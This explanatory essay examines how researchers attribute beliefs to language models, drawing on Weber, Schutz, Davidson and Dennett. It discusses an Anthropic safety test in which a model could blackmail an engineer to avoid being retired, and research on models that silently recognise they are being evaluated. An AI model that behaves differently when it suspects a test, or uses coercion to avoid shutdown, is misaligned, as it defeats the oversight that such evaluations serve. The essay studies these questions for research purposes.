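# Attributing beliefs and intentions to AI models with and without self-reports

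## What is claimed when someone says that a model believes or wants something?

People explain one another's actions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Researchers now apply the same terms to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write that a model "believes" a tool is broken, "wants" a high score or "intends" to mislead a user. Sometimes the model has reported this itself, but often researchers infer it from the model's behavior or from measurements of its internal workings. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such inferences are justified, partly because they mean different things by the same sentence.

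In one of the safety tests at the AI company Anthropic, a model in a simulated workplace learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 does not, and its written reasoning never raises the possibility of a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) nevertheless presents this transcript as a likely instance of a pattern found in several places, in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

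One can ask what would make that sentence true, what would count as evidence for it, and what it is useful for. It is useful as a warning that a test result may not generalise. Testing a model makes sense only if its behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) treats this assumption as the basis of both capability and safety benchmarks. If Claude spared Kyle because it believed he was fictional, the result is little evidence of how it would treat a real engineer. A tester might take that warning seriously while doubting that the attribution is literally true. Some philosophers regard all such attributions as convenient fictions.

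### What an observer has to go on

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, and then train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding from the training procedure that such a system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot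 reason. They call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their argument does not show that models have beliefs, only that finding out requires studying the trained model.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between taking in text and producing it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls them "long lists of numbers". A single activation is the list for one piece of text at one layer. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations differ with every text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this difference to the old distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent states. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional,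 and a network would store its counterpart in the weights. A judgement someone is making now is occurrent, and its counterpart would be in the activations. The claim about Kyle concerns an occurrent judgement. It is true only if Claude took this scenario for a test while answering, and a general readiness to recognise tests would not be enough.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether it did:

- What the model does. This covers its choices, the tools it uses and its assertions, meaning its statements about the world.
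- What the model says about itself. Such a self-report can turn up unprompted in its reasoning or its reply, or it can answer a question.
- What someone measures inside the model. A probe, for instance, is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations.

A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activation and observe what happens to the output. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a probe detects whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If erasing that information makes the model produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, the model was relying on it.

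These kinds of evidence can disagree. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models and found that a probe's reading for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would write that it was being tested.

### Assertions, self-reports and decoded text

"Paris is in France" is an assertion, and "I think this is a test" is a self-report. A remark like "This is a test" falls between them. It is about the situation and does not mention any state of the speaker, but in a person it would express the belief without describing it. Researchers who measure how often models "verbalize" awareness of testing generally count both self-reports and remarks of this kind, usually by having another language model read the transcript and flag them. The difference seldom matters for their purposes, but anyone who says that a belief requires a self-report has to decide whether "This is a test"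 is enough.

A self-report is also evidence of what a model believes when asked, not necessarily of what it believed earlier. Suppose the testers had let Claude finish with Kyle and then asked whether the scenario was an evaluation. A "yes" would show what Claude concluded after being asked, but not whether it had recognised the test while working on the original prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, object to the whole method of asking on these grounds, since the question changes the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model may connect clues when asked that it had not connected before, and that it may not answer honestly.

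Their alternative produces text that is easy to mistake for a self-report. They train one copy of the model under study to turn a single activation into a passage of text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For the Kyle transcript, the text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

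A separately trained network wrote the first-person sentence to describe an activation, which is a list of numbers, so the sentence is not something Claude said in its conversation about Kyle. Decoded text of this kind should therefore be grouped with measurements such as a probe's output. Unlike a probe's output, it can confabulate, fluently describing things that are not there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found decoded passages that mentioned phrases absent from the original text, and they advise looking for recurring themes and distrusting particular details. Training checks only whether the activation can be rebuilt from the passage, not whether the passage is true.

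### Content is not enough

Even if the tool worked perfectly and showed that something about testing was active in the model while it dealt with Kyle, that would not be enough to attribute a belief. Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, states directed at something that a that-clause can express. Anyone who attributes one has to get both the content (that this is a test) and the attitude towards it right.

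Chalmers explains why an attribution must specify both a content and an attitude. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to determine the content, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the content is not enough to determine the attitude either. For example, an AI system that handles loan applications may represent that members of some group are often denied loans. This could be an accurate belief, a goal that would make the system an instrument of discrimination, or merely a supposition the system uses to work out what would follow.

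"This is a test" allows the same variety. Claude might have believed it. It might have given it a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.3, enough to make it careful. It might have supposed it for a step of reasoning and then dropped it. Or it might have been representing a test that someone else had mentioned, with no view about its own situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found examples of this last possibility when they ran their tool on fifty transcripts of ordinary programming work. The tool flagged two as showing awareness of evaluation, but both were conversations about how to design evaluations. The model was representing evaluations, but that gives no reason to infer that it thought it was being tested.

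Many people take beliefs to be mental states that only something with a mind can have. Chalmers proposes a less demanding notion, the generalized propositional attitude, for those who want to set that dispute aside. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A researcher who writes that Claude "believed" something may mean only that it had a state of this kind, with content that guides what the model does. A reader may still take the researcher to be claiming that Claude has a mind.

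### Tests that define and tests that give evidence

One way to reduce the confusion is to state an operational criterion, which is what an observer would have to find before using the word. Examples are "the model answers yes when asked whether this is a test" and "the probe's reading exceeds a certain threshold".

The physicist Percy Bridgman stated the idea in its most radical form in 1927, when he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts his main example, length. People measure a room with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light there and back. Bridgman considered these strictly two concepts. He let them share a name for the practical reason that the two methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used.

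Under Bridgman's rule, belief measured by asking a model and belief measured by a probe would be two concepts, which could share a name only if the methods agreed. In the models Heidari and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between the probe's readings and what the models wrote stayed below 0.19 at every layer, so the rule would require two names.

Few philosophers would now go that far. Most distinguish between a test that fixes what a term means and a test that gives evidence that the term applies. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's medical example, if medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, finding the bacillus settles the diagnosis by definition. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience to associate with the disease and which can mislead them. Hertzberg observes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that when people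 ask "How does one know?" in ordinary speech, they are usually asking for evidence of this latter kind.

The practical difference is whether the test can be wrong. If "believes it is being evaluated" simply meant a high probe reading, the probe could not be wrong about the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat their tool as fallible. They call the model's true belief unobservable, and they check the tool by changing the circumstances, for example by rewriting test questions to look more like real requests, and seeing whether the measured awareness falls. On the blackmail test as a whole, the decoded text showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. The researchers concluded that the tool had missed some of it, which would be impossible if the tool's output defined the belief.

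### How much has to rest on a self-report?

The natural objection to the claim about Kyle is "It never said so." People who raise this objection may be making any of three demands, and better measurements would satisfy only some of them.

The strictest requirement is that there is no attitude without a self-report. On this view the sentence about Claude is false, or perhaps meaningless, and no finding about activations could make it true. Taken literally, the requirement is hard to meet even for people, who hold many beliefs they never mention. A defender would more likely require only that the believer *would* report the belief if asked. Whether the sentence is true then depends on what Claude would have answered if asked during its exchange with Kyle. Researchers can rerun the transcript up to that point and insert the question, but this changes the input, and they wanted to know about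 the original run.

A more moderate position is that Claude may have believed it was facing a test, but nobody could know this without a self-report. On this view, the researchers should not assert that Claude believed it, even if it is true. They could write only that the activations resembled those the model produces when a prompt explicitly tells it that it is being tested. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why a self-report gives knowledge when other evidence cannot. For people, the usual explanation is that each of us has some special access to our own mind. Whether a language model has anything comparable is an empirical question, and Chalmers notes in his discussion of written reasoning that a model's account of its own reasoning is often inaccurate.

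The weakest demand is that researchers look for a self-report and give it weight as one fallible source of evidence among several. They may attribute the belief without a self-report if the other evidence is good enough, and they may reject a self-report that they do find. If Claude had said that Kyle was obviously fictional, that would have been strong evidence that it believed so, but not proof.

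On this last view, silence is also evidence, and it is stronger the more often the model mentions the tests that it recognises. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never mentions a test that it has not recognised, and that before reading the transcript an observer thinks it equally likely that the model recognised this one or did not. If the model mentions nine in ten of the tests that it recognises, its silence lowers the probability that it recognised this one from 50% to about 9%. If it mentions one in fifty, the probability falls only to about 49.5%. In each of the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, at least 93.9% of answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness that their judge could find. Real models therefore seem closer to the second case, though these figures cover all answers, whether or not the model recognised the test.

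Two philosophical theories of what makes an attribution true underlie much of the later argument. Interpretationism holds that a system has an attitude if and only if attributing it explains or predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Representationalism holds that having an attitude requires an internal state that carries the attitude's content and plays the right causal role. In these simple forms, neither theory requires a system to report a belief in order to have it. The case for requiring self-reports comes more naturally from the study of human action, where investigators can usually ask people what they were doing and why.

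## Does understanding people require their own account of what they mean?

Even with people, asking is not always possible or sufficient. Historians cannot ask the dead why they acted, and jurors often have to decide what a defendant intended even though he denies it. German scholars used the word *Verstehen* ("understanding") for grasping an action from the perspective of the person who performs it, and from the late nineteenth century social scientists argued about whether this was a separate kind of knowledge. According to Martindale's encyclopedia article *Verstehen* (1968), positivists held that explanation has the same logic in physics and in the study of society, while their opponents held that the methods of physics, however adapted, could not capture human experience. One of these opponents, the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, thought that fully understanding other people required reliving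 their experience. This takes empathy, and an observer could try to do it even if the other person had never said anything about himself.

### Weber's definition of action and his two tests

The sociologist Max Weber (d. 1920) adopted the idea of Verstehen but left out the reliving. In *Definition of Sociology*, a posthumous translation, Weber (1994) counts human behaviour, including deliberately doing nothing, as action "when and insofar as the acting individual attaches a subjective meaning to it". The meaning is subjective because it is what the actor has in mind, whether or not it is correct.

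Weber gives the example of a man chopping wood. Anyone watching can see what he is doing, but explaining why he does it requires knowing his motive. He may be working for a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage, and his movements could look the same in each case. The observer does not need to have felt the same things ("one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar"), though Weber writes that it helps to imagine oneself in the actor's place.

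People also don't have to be able to state the meaning of their actions. Weber thought that habit or impulse governs most action, and that people are usually in a state of "inarticulate half-consciousness" about its meaning or not conscious of it at all. He considered action with a fully conscious, explicit meaning a marginal case. Sociologists may still reason as if people acted on clear purposes, provided they keep checking how far real conduct departs from that assumption.

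People can also be wrong about their motives. According to Weber, a person's conscious motives may hide his real ones from him, so even honest self-analysis has "only a relative value". The sociologist then has to describe a motive that was never fully part of the person's conscious intention. Weber calls this a borderline case of interpretation, but he does not exclude it. Psychologists have since studied people's mistakes about their own motives experimentally, under the name of confabulation.

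Weber defines action by the meaning the actor attaches to it, yet he holds that the actor is mostly only half aware of that meaning. He does not say directly what determines which meaning the actor attached, but he offers two tests for the observer's interpretation.

An interpretation has *adequacy on the level of meaning* if its parts form a pattern that we recognise as typical, given our habits of thought and feeling. It has *causal adequacy* if experience shows some probability that events will take the course it describes. Weber illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The correct solution to a problem is adequate on the level of meaning because it fits our norms of calculation. Causal adequacy concerns how likely people are to reach that solution and which mistakes they typically make, which we learn from statistics.

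Weber borrowed the causal test from a debate about legal responsibility. Eberle (2014), in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*, traces it to the physiologist and probability theorist Johannes von Kries. Von Kries imagined a coachman who falls asleep and drives off the road, where lightning kills his passenger. If the coachman had stayed awake, the passenger might have lived. But a coachman falling asleep does not generally make death by lightning more likely, so the sleep is not an adequate cause of the death.

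A correct explanation of a typical action has to pass both tests. A regularity that passes only the causal test remains, in Weber's words, "an incomprehensible statistical probability", however precisely it is measured. Even an interpretation that makes perfect sense is a hypothesis until there is evidence that people behave that way. Gresham's law passes both. It holds that people keep coins worth more than their official value and spend the others, which is easy to understand, and statistics confirm that the undervalued coins disappear from circulation. Weber contrasts it with the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia shaped the whole of Western culture. Historians can compare Greece only with the few places where the Persians won, such as Egypt and Jerusalem, so the theory depends heavily on its plausibility.

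### Abel and Nagel on the evidence for motives

The American sociologist Theodore Abel made the best-known case against Verstehen in *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948). In one of his examples, the temperature suddenly drops, and Abel sees a neighbour get up from his desk, chop wood, light a fire and go back to work. Abel concludes that the neighbour felt cold and wanted to get warm.

Abel then analyses this inference. He had observed only the weather and the fire. He assumed that the neighbour felt cold because he knew from his own experience how a cold spell feels, and he linked that feeling to the fire with a maxim, also from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the neighbour felt cold. The neighbour might have been expecting guests, or have had letters to burn. Either explanation would make equally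 good sense, and we can't use empathy to tell which is true. To find out, one would have to check, for instance, whether the neighbour also lights fires on warm days.

Abel concluded that Verstehen relieves our puzzlement and supplies hunches but verifies nothing. *Dialogism, Verstehen meeting or mis-meeting*, a later essay, criticizes his examples for staying at the level of individuals, whereas historians and sociologists mostly want to understand groups and cultures. The description is fair, but it hardly weakens his argument. Someone guessing at the motives of a whole foreign culture has less personal experience to draw on, so they need independent evidence even more.

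Abel's conclusion is also closer to Weber's than it looks, since Weber had already called an interpretation that merely makes sense "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis". But once the evidence has been gathered, Abel relies on the observed regularity alone to explain the action, whereas Weber thinks the regularity explains it only if one can also see what the action meant to the person doing it. Philosophers influenced by logical positivism generally took Abel's side. McCarthy (1974), in a paper that reuses Abel's title, *The Operation Called Verstehen*, describes their treatments of the subject as the "whittling down to size of an outsized concept".

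The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a more general demand for evidence at a symposium in 1952. Schutz (1954) summarises and replies to Nagel's argument in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*. According to Nagel, anyone who explains behaviour by a motive assumes that the person is in a certain psychological state, and that such states regularly occur together with one another and with that kind of behaviour. Either assumption may be false, he argued, and imagining oneself in the person's place confirms neither.

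In the case of Abel's neighbour, the two assumptions are that he felt cold and that people who feel cold tend to light fires. If he said "I was freezing", that would support the first assumption but would be little evidence for the second. So even a sincere report supports only part of the explanation.

Nagel thought science could study motives. In his view, we can know what people feel from what they do, without feeling it ourselves, much as chemists learned the atomic makeup of water from how it behaves. He saw no sharp divide between explaining an action by its meaning and explaining an event by its causes.

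### What Schutz meant by "subjective"

Alfred Schutz had set out to give Weber's sociology a philosophical foundation. He emigrated to the United States in 1939, after Hitler annexed Austria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*. In his 1954 reply, he agrees with Nagel that social science must proceed by controlled inference, that others must be able to check its claims, and that a method requiring scientists to identify with the people they study would produce only a private picture. He adds that he knows of no prominent social scientist who ever proposed such a method.

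Schutz's main objection is that the critics have misidentified Verstehen. He argues that it is primarily the way people perceive one another in everyday life, and only secondarily something scientists do. We see a neighbour posting a letter, without first seeing an arm move and then working out its purpose. We learn to do this as we grow up, much as we learn our way around the physical world, and it has nothing to do with introspection.

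Other people can also examine our everyday judgments about what someone meant. Jurors argue over whether a killing was premeditated, under rules of evidence, and an appeal court can review their decision. These everyday judgments also yield good predictions. Someone who posts a letter in New York can expect it to reach Chicago because she relies on postal workers to act on their usual motives, though she has never met them or asked them what they mean by their work.

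Schutz thinks the two sides misunderstood each other because they used "subjective" differently. The critics called Verstehen subjective because they thought it depended on the observer's uncheckable intuition, whereas Weber called it subjective because it aims at what an action means to the actor, rather than to his partner or a neutral onlooker. Anyone can still check a claim that is subjective in Weber's sense. For example, "She kept the shop closed because she was waiting for prices to rise" is about her point of view, but her order book may contain evidence for or against it.

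Schutz argues that social scientists should use categories of this kind because the people they study, unlike molecules, have already sorted their own world. The scientist's concepts are therefore "constructs of the constructs made by the actors". A film of a tribal pageant may not show whether the performers are preparing for war, trading or welcoming an ambassador. Refusing to sell at a given price is as much an economic act as selling, but there is nothing to film. Witchcraft was part of social reality for the people of seventeenth-century Salem, and their conduct makes little sense without it.

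He goes on to describe how a theorist can build objective knowledge out of such material:

1. The theorist observes a typical course of action, such as a manufacturer deciding how much to produce.
2. He imagines an actor who would behave in this way, and gives this actor only the beliefs and goals that the conduct requires. Schutz calls the result a "homunculus" or a "puppet".
3. He changes the puppet's circumstances while keeping its motives the same, and works out what it would do.

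Schutz borrows an example from the economist Fritz Machlup, in which a theorist compares how much of the same commodity a producer would make under unregulated competition and under a cartel's restrictions. Nobody supposes that this imagined producer, which Schutz calls a puppet, has a mind, or that a real manufacturer has told anyone its motives. The attributed goals belong in the model because they help the theorist predict typical conduct.

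Critics have since argued that Schutz misread Nagel, and Schutz's own summary of Nagel gives them some support. Schutz argues at length that if we admit only sensory observation, we lose everything that a camera cannot record, such as refusals to sell and beliefs in witches. But in that summary, Nagel allows inferences from observed behaviour to unobserved states and compares them to inferences about atoms. Someone who accepts on such evidence that atoms exist can also accept that a person believes in witches. Much of Schutz's argument therefore does not apply to Nagel.

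His point about sorting holds up better. An observer has to tell war dances from receptions before counting them, and that requires the performers' categories. Nagel could answer that the sorting is itself a testable hypothesis. McCarthy describes such a test. A claim that a group's activity follows certain rules predicts what members will do in situations where the rules apply. If they do something else, the observer may have the rules wrong, or something may have interfered, as in any science. It is also possible that someone broke a rule the observer had identified correctly, which has no parallel in chemistry.

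### Must the actor recognise the explanation?

Schutz limits the motives a theorist can give his puppets by requiring that the model be logically consistent and satisfy what he calls the postulate of adequacy. Under this postulate, if a real person acted as the model describes, he and the people around him would have to be able to understand the act through common sense alone.

The postulate does not give the actor a veto over explanations of his behavior. Suppose a man gives generously to charity whenever his colleagues are watching, and a sociologist attributes to him a wish to be admired. The man understands this explanation and indignantly denies it. The explanation still satisfies the postulate because it makes sense to him. He need not accept it or ever have given it himself. The postulate excludes only explanations in terms that have no connection with how people ordinarily make sense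 of one another.

But Schutz also writes that, strictly speaking, "the actor and he alone knows what he does", why he does it, and where his action starts and ends. That would seem to make the actor's report the best evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with Weber's warning about motives that people hide from themselves. Schutz's method does not depend on the actor's special knowledge, though. He says that we understand other people through types because we can know their motives only in fragments, and that the theorist's puppets are a more disciplined version of the types everyone uses.

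Eberle worries that the postulate is too weak. It requires only that the act would be understandable if someone performed it, so a model can meet it even if nobody ever behaves that way. In 1943 Schutz still required that a model be compatible with all of our everyday and scientific experience. The final version drops this condition, and Eberle argues that this also removes most of what Weber had meant by causal adequacy. He attributes the change to the Austrian economists among whom Schutz had worked, who reasoned mostly from simple assumptions and seldom from data. Machlup, citing Schutz, held that the fundamental assumptions of economics need to be understandable but do not need independent verification. By that standard, a model in which everybody constantly calculates costs and benefits passes easily.

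Schutz says that observation can check each step in building and using a model, and he wants models that predict. Still, it is a real loss that his two postulates, unlike Weber's causal test, do not by themselves require any prediction to come true.

Eberle proposes a stricter rule, under which a construct is fully adequate only if it captures how the actual people understood what they were doing. He accepts that nobody can reach this ideal, since we grasp another person's perspective only in part. Researchers who adopted the rule would have much more reason to interview people and study how they talk. An interview would still be only evidence about the person's perspective, and it could mislead.

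Other critics think the postulate asks for too much, because it limits in advance what social science may discover. The true explanation of some pattern of behaviour might be something that the people involved could not make sense of in their own terms. Weber allowed that researchers might one day find "non-understandable uniformities" beneath conduct that looked meaningful, and he thought sociologists should then treat them as given facts, like the need for food.

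### Young children who cannot say what they think

Schutz could assume that an actor shares the common sense of his fellows. We can't assume this of infants and animals, and we can't ask them what they mean. Weber was pessimistic about such cases. He wrote that even a specialist could hardly say whether experiments would ever show that social insects probably act with a subjective meaning. Psychologists have since developed experiments of roughly this kind for infants and apes.

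Many of these studies concern false beliefs. In the usual test for older children, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The experimenter then asks the child where she will look for it. Most children under about four name the object's actual location. But the question is wordy, and a younger child might understand the situation without managing to answer. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, therefore asked no question and recorded where children looked.

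The children, aged 25 months, watched films of a woman sitting behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. In the opening films a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up, and the woman reached through the window above that box. This taught the children that the light meant she was about to reach for the ball. In the test film the woman turned away, and while her back was turned the puppet took the ball out of the scene. She then turned back and the windows lit up. Since the ball was in neither box, a child who looked towards one of the windows could not be looking towards the ball. The experimenters also varied when the woman turned away, so that children could not get the right answer by always looking at the last box to have held the ball.

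Of the 20 children whose looks the researchers counted, 17 looked first at the window above the box where the woman should have believed the ball was. Random choices would produce a result at least this good about once in 780 tries. The researchers concluded that two-year-olds can attribute a false belief to someone else. This conclusion also attributes a belief to the children, that the woman thinks the ball is in a certain box, although no child had said so.

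Perner and Ruffman (2005), in *Infants' Insight into the Mind*, had already offered a rival explanation for an earlier experiment with 15-month-olds, and it fits this one as well. The children may have learned the behavioural rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. A child using this rule has to keep track of what the woman saw, but doesn't need to understand that she believes anything. In most situations the two explanations make the same prediction about where children will look.

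To separate them, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, gave some infants an opaque blindfold to wear and others a trick blindfold that looked the same but was transparent. Each infant then watched the woman put on the same kind of blindfold while the puppet removed the ball. Both groups saw the same outward behaviour, but only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked where the woman would reach if she had a false belief. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what she could see, which a rule about outward behaviour would not let them do. A defender of the rule can still reply that working out what someone sees is not yet working out what she believes.

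The more serious problem was that several other laboratories failed to reproduce the 2007 result. Two of its three authors then joined a new attempt. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A Two-Lab Direct Replication Attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original films. Only about half looked to the correct window when the woman had a false belief, and the proportion was similar when predicting her reach did not require considering her beliefs. Because the children did not reliably anticipate her reach in either case, the researchers concluded that the method cannot show whether children of this age understand false beliefs. The blindfold study used the same kind of measure, which makes its result less secure.

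This is the situation that Abel warned about. The belief explanation made excellent sense of 17 looks out of 20, and so passed Weber's test of meaning, but its causal support gave way when more children took part. At no point did the argument turn on the children's silence. The critics asked whether the effect was real and whether a simpler explanation would predict it equally well. (A philosopher such as Donald Davidson, who held that only creatures with language have beliefs, would object at an earlier stage.)

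### Report, empathy or subjective categories

None of the four writers required an actor's own report before attributing a motive to him. Weber comes closest to rejecting such a requirement, since he thought that most people could not give a full report most of the time and that an honest one could be wrong. Schutz thought the actor had special knowledge of his own action, but required only that an explanation make sense to the actor.

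Dilthey thought empathy was required, but these four did not. Weber thought it helped, Abel considered it a source of hunches, and Nagel thought it was unnecessary. Schutz denied that Verstehen was a matter of empathy at all.

The remaining disagreement is over whether explaining human action requires subjective categories, such as motives. Weber and Schutz thought it did, but only Weber explicitly required evidence that people behave as those categories would lead us to expect. Nagel and Abel accepted motives where the evidence supported them, but saw no reason why a science of behaviour had to include any. They thought a motive should be judged like any other hypothesis, by whether it explains behaviour better than the alternatives.

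## Can behaviour alone show what a system believes?

Abel could explain his neighbour's fire because the two men shared a language and a way of life. From 1960 onwards, several philosophers asked how much an observer could work out without either. They imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and has to discover both what their sentences mean and what they believe. Donald Davidson called this radical interpretation. The interpreter can't begin by asking people what they believe, since she can't yet phrase the question or understand the answer. If she can succeed anyway, attributing beliefs doesn't depend on self-reports.

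### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

W. V. Quine opened the discussion in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a linguist who has to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist can see what is happening around the speaker. Once he has guessed which signs mean yes and no, he can also ask "Gavagai?" in other situations and record who assents. If people assent when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is, he tentatively translates "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit". He then splits longer sentences into recurring parts and guesses what each contributes. Quine advised him to distrust any translation that makes the locals believe obvious absurdities, because the translation is more likely to be wrong than the locals are to believe such things.

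Quine's linguist ends up with a translation manual. Davidson, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), wanted the speaker's beliefs as well, and he allowed the interpreter to know which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. She notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him.
2. She collects more cases, from Kurt and from other German speakers, and conjectures that "Es regnet" is true just when it is raining near the speaker.
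3. She makes similar conjectures about other sentences and fits them into one theory, which derives the conditions under which each sentence is true from its parts.
4. She reads off the beliefs. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, he believes that it is raining.

The second step is the difficult one. Kurt holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If he says "Es regnet" on a dry day, he may be wrong about the weather or she may have misunderstood the sentence. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which she prefers interpretations that make speakers consistent and, in her view, mostly right. He thought this was necessary because an interpreter who found Kurt wrong about almost everything would have no reason left to think she had identified his beliefs.

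An interpreter describes others' beliefs and intentions in her own language. Hopkins explains that anyone who can use the sentence "The moon is blue" knows that it is true if and only if the moon is blue, and that we describe other people's minds with sentences we understand in this way.

Davidson's evidence therefore consists of assertions and signs of assent. When Kurt says "Es regnet", he is talking about the weather, and he never has to say that he believes it is raining. Davidson tied belief to language but not to self-reports. His method assumes that the interpreter can tell when Kurt holds a sentence true, which she can't do if he is lying or rehearsing a play.

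In later work Davidson began by asking which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. He took the idea from Frank Ramsey, who had shown in the 1920s how to infer both degrees of belief and strengths of desire from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose a bet wins two points if it rains and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about points should accept it if she thinks the chance of rain is above one in three, so her choice reveals something about her degree of belief even though she hasn't stated it.

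David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information in his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974). She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his head, and has to say what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis used her to dramatise the question of how the physical facts settle which attitudes Karl has, not to propose a method of investigation. He required, among other things, that Karl's beliefs and desires be ones that a person with Karl's experience could reasonably have, and that they give Karl good reasons for what he does.

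The example of the woman with the umbrella shows how these constraints narrow the candidates. If she believed it would stay dry and wanted to travel light, she would have no reason to take it. Believing that umbrellas cause rain and wanting to get wet would make the act reasonable, but nothing in her experience supports that belief. She might still be taking it because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, or because she means to return it to a friend, and only more of her behaviour can separate these two explanations.

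### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett applied the same reasoning to any system whose behaviour it predicts. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's parts, while someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess computer do this all the time. They could not calculate its next move from its circuits, but they can see that it "wants" to save its queen.

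Someone could take this stance while denying that the computer believes anything, but interpretationists hold that enough predictive success makes the attribution true. In a recent formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires must predict its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

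The definition doesn't say how well the intentional stance must predict a system's behaviour, which could make belief seem a matter of the observer's taste. A forum post about Dennett, *grokking the intentional stance*, accepts something close to this and concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Dennett himself held that the patterns in behaviour are real, and an observer who ignores them will make worse predictions than one who uses them.

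Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a reason to apply interpretationism to language models. Models can invent a name for something and keep using it, although no human text ever used that name for that thing. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on other people's words, as a photocopier does, because its sentences would then inherit their meaning from human texts. The difficulty disappears if the model intends the name to refer to the thing, as a person does when naming a boat. An interpretationist can attribute that intention from patterns in the model's behaviour as a whole, without first finding a particular state inside it.

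Researchers who study deception in AI systems have adopted Dennett's approach because they need some notion of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a system with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, and says that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. The paper also warns that attributing beliefs this way is sometimes much harder with language models than with people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

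### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist's hypothesis into a statistical test. They prepared 500 cases of each of three kinds of problem in which the model must judge whether something is true or false. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a United States health survey, with details such as age, weight and diabetes, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judges whether one particular player is. In the third, it reads what two groups of participants saw in a social-science experiment and judges whether the first group's average response was higher.

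For every case, the researchers put 16 differently worded requests to the model. Three ask how likely the thing is, in the form of a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision and state what is at stake, using three wordings at four levels each. At one of these levels the kidney requests run:

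- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not.

Anyone who simply wants the best expected result should treat these as the same problem. In general, a bet that gains *r* points and risks one is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), so gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. (The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein doubt that bets can elicit a model's beliefs at all.)

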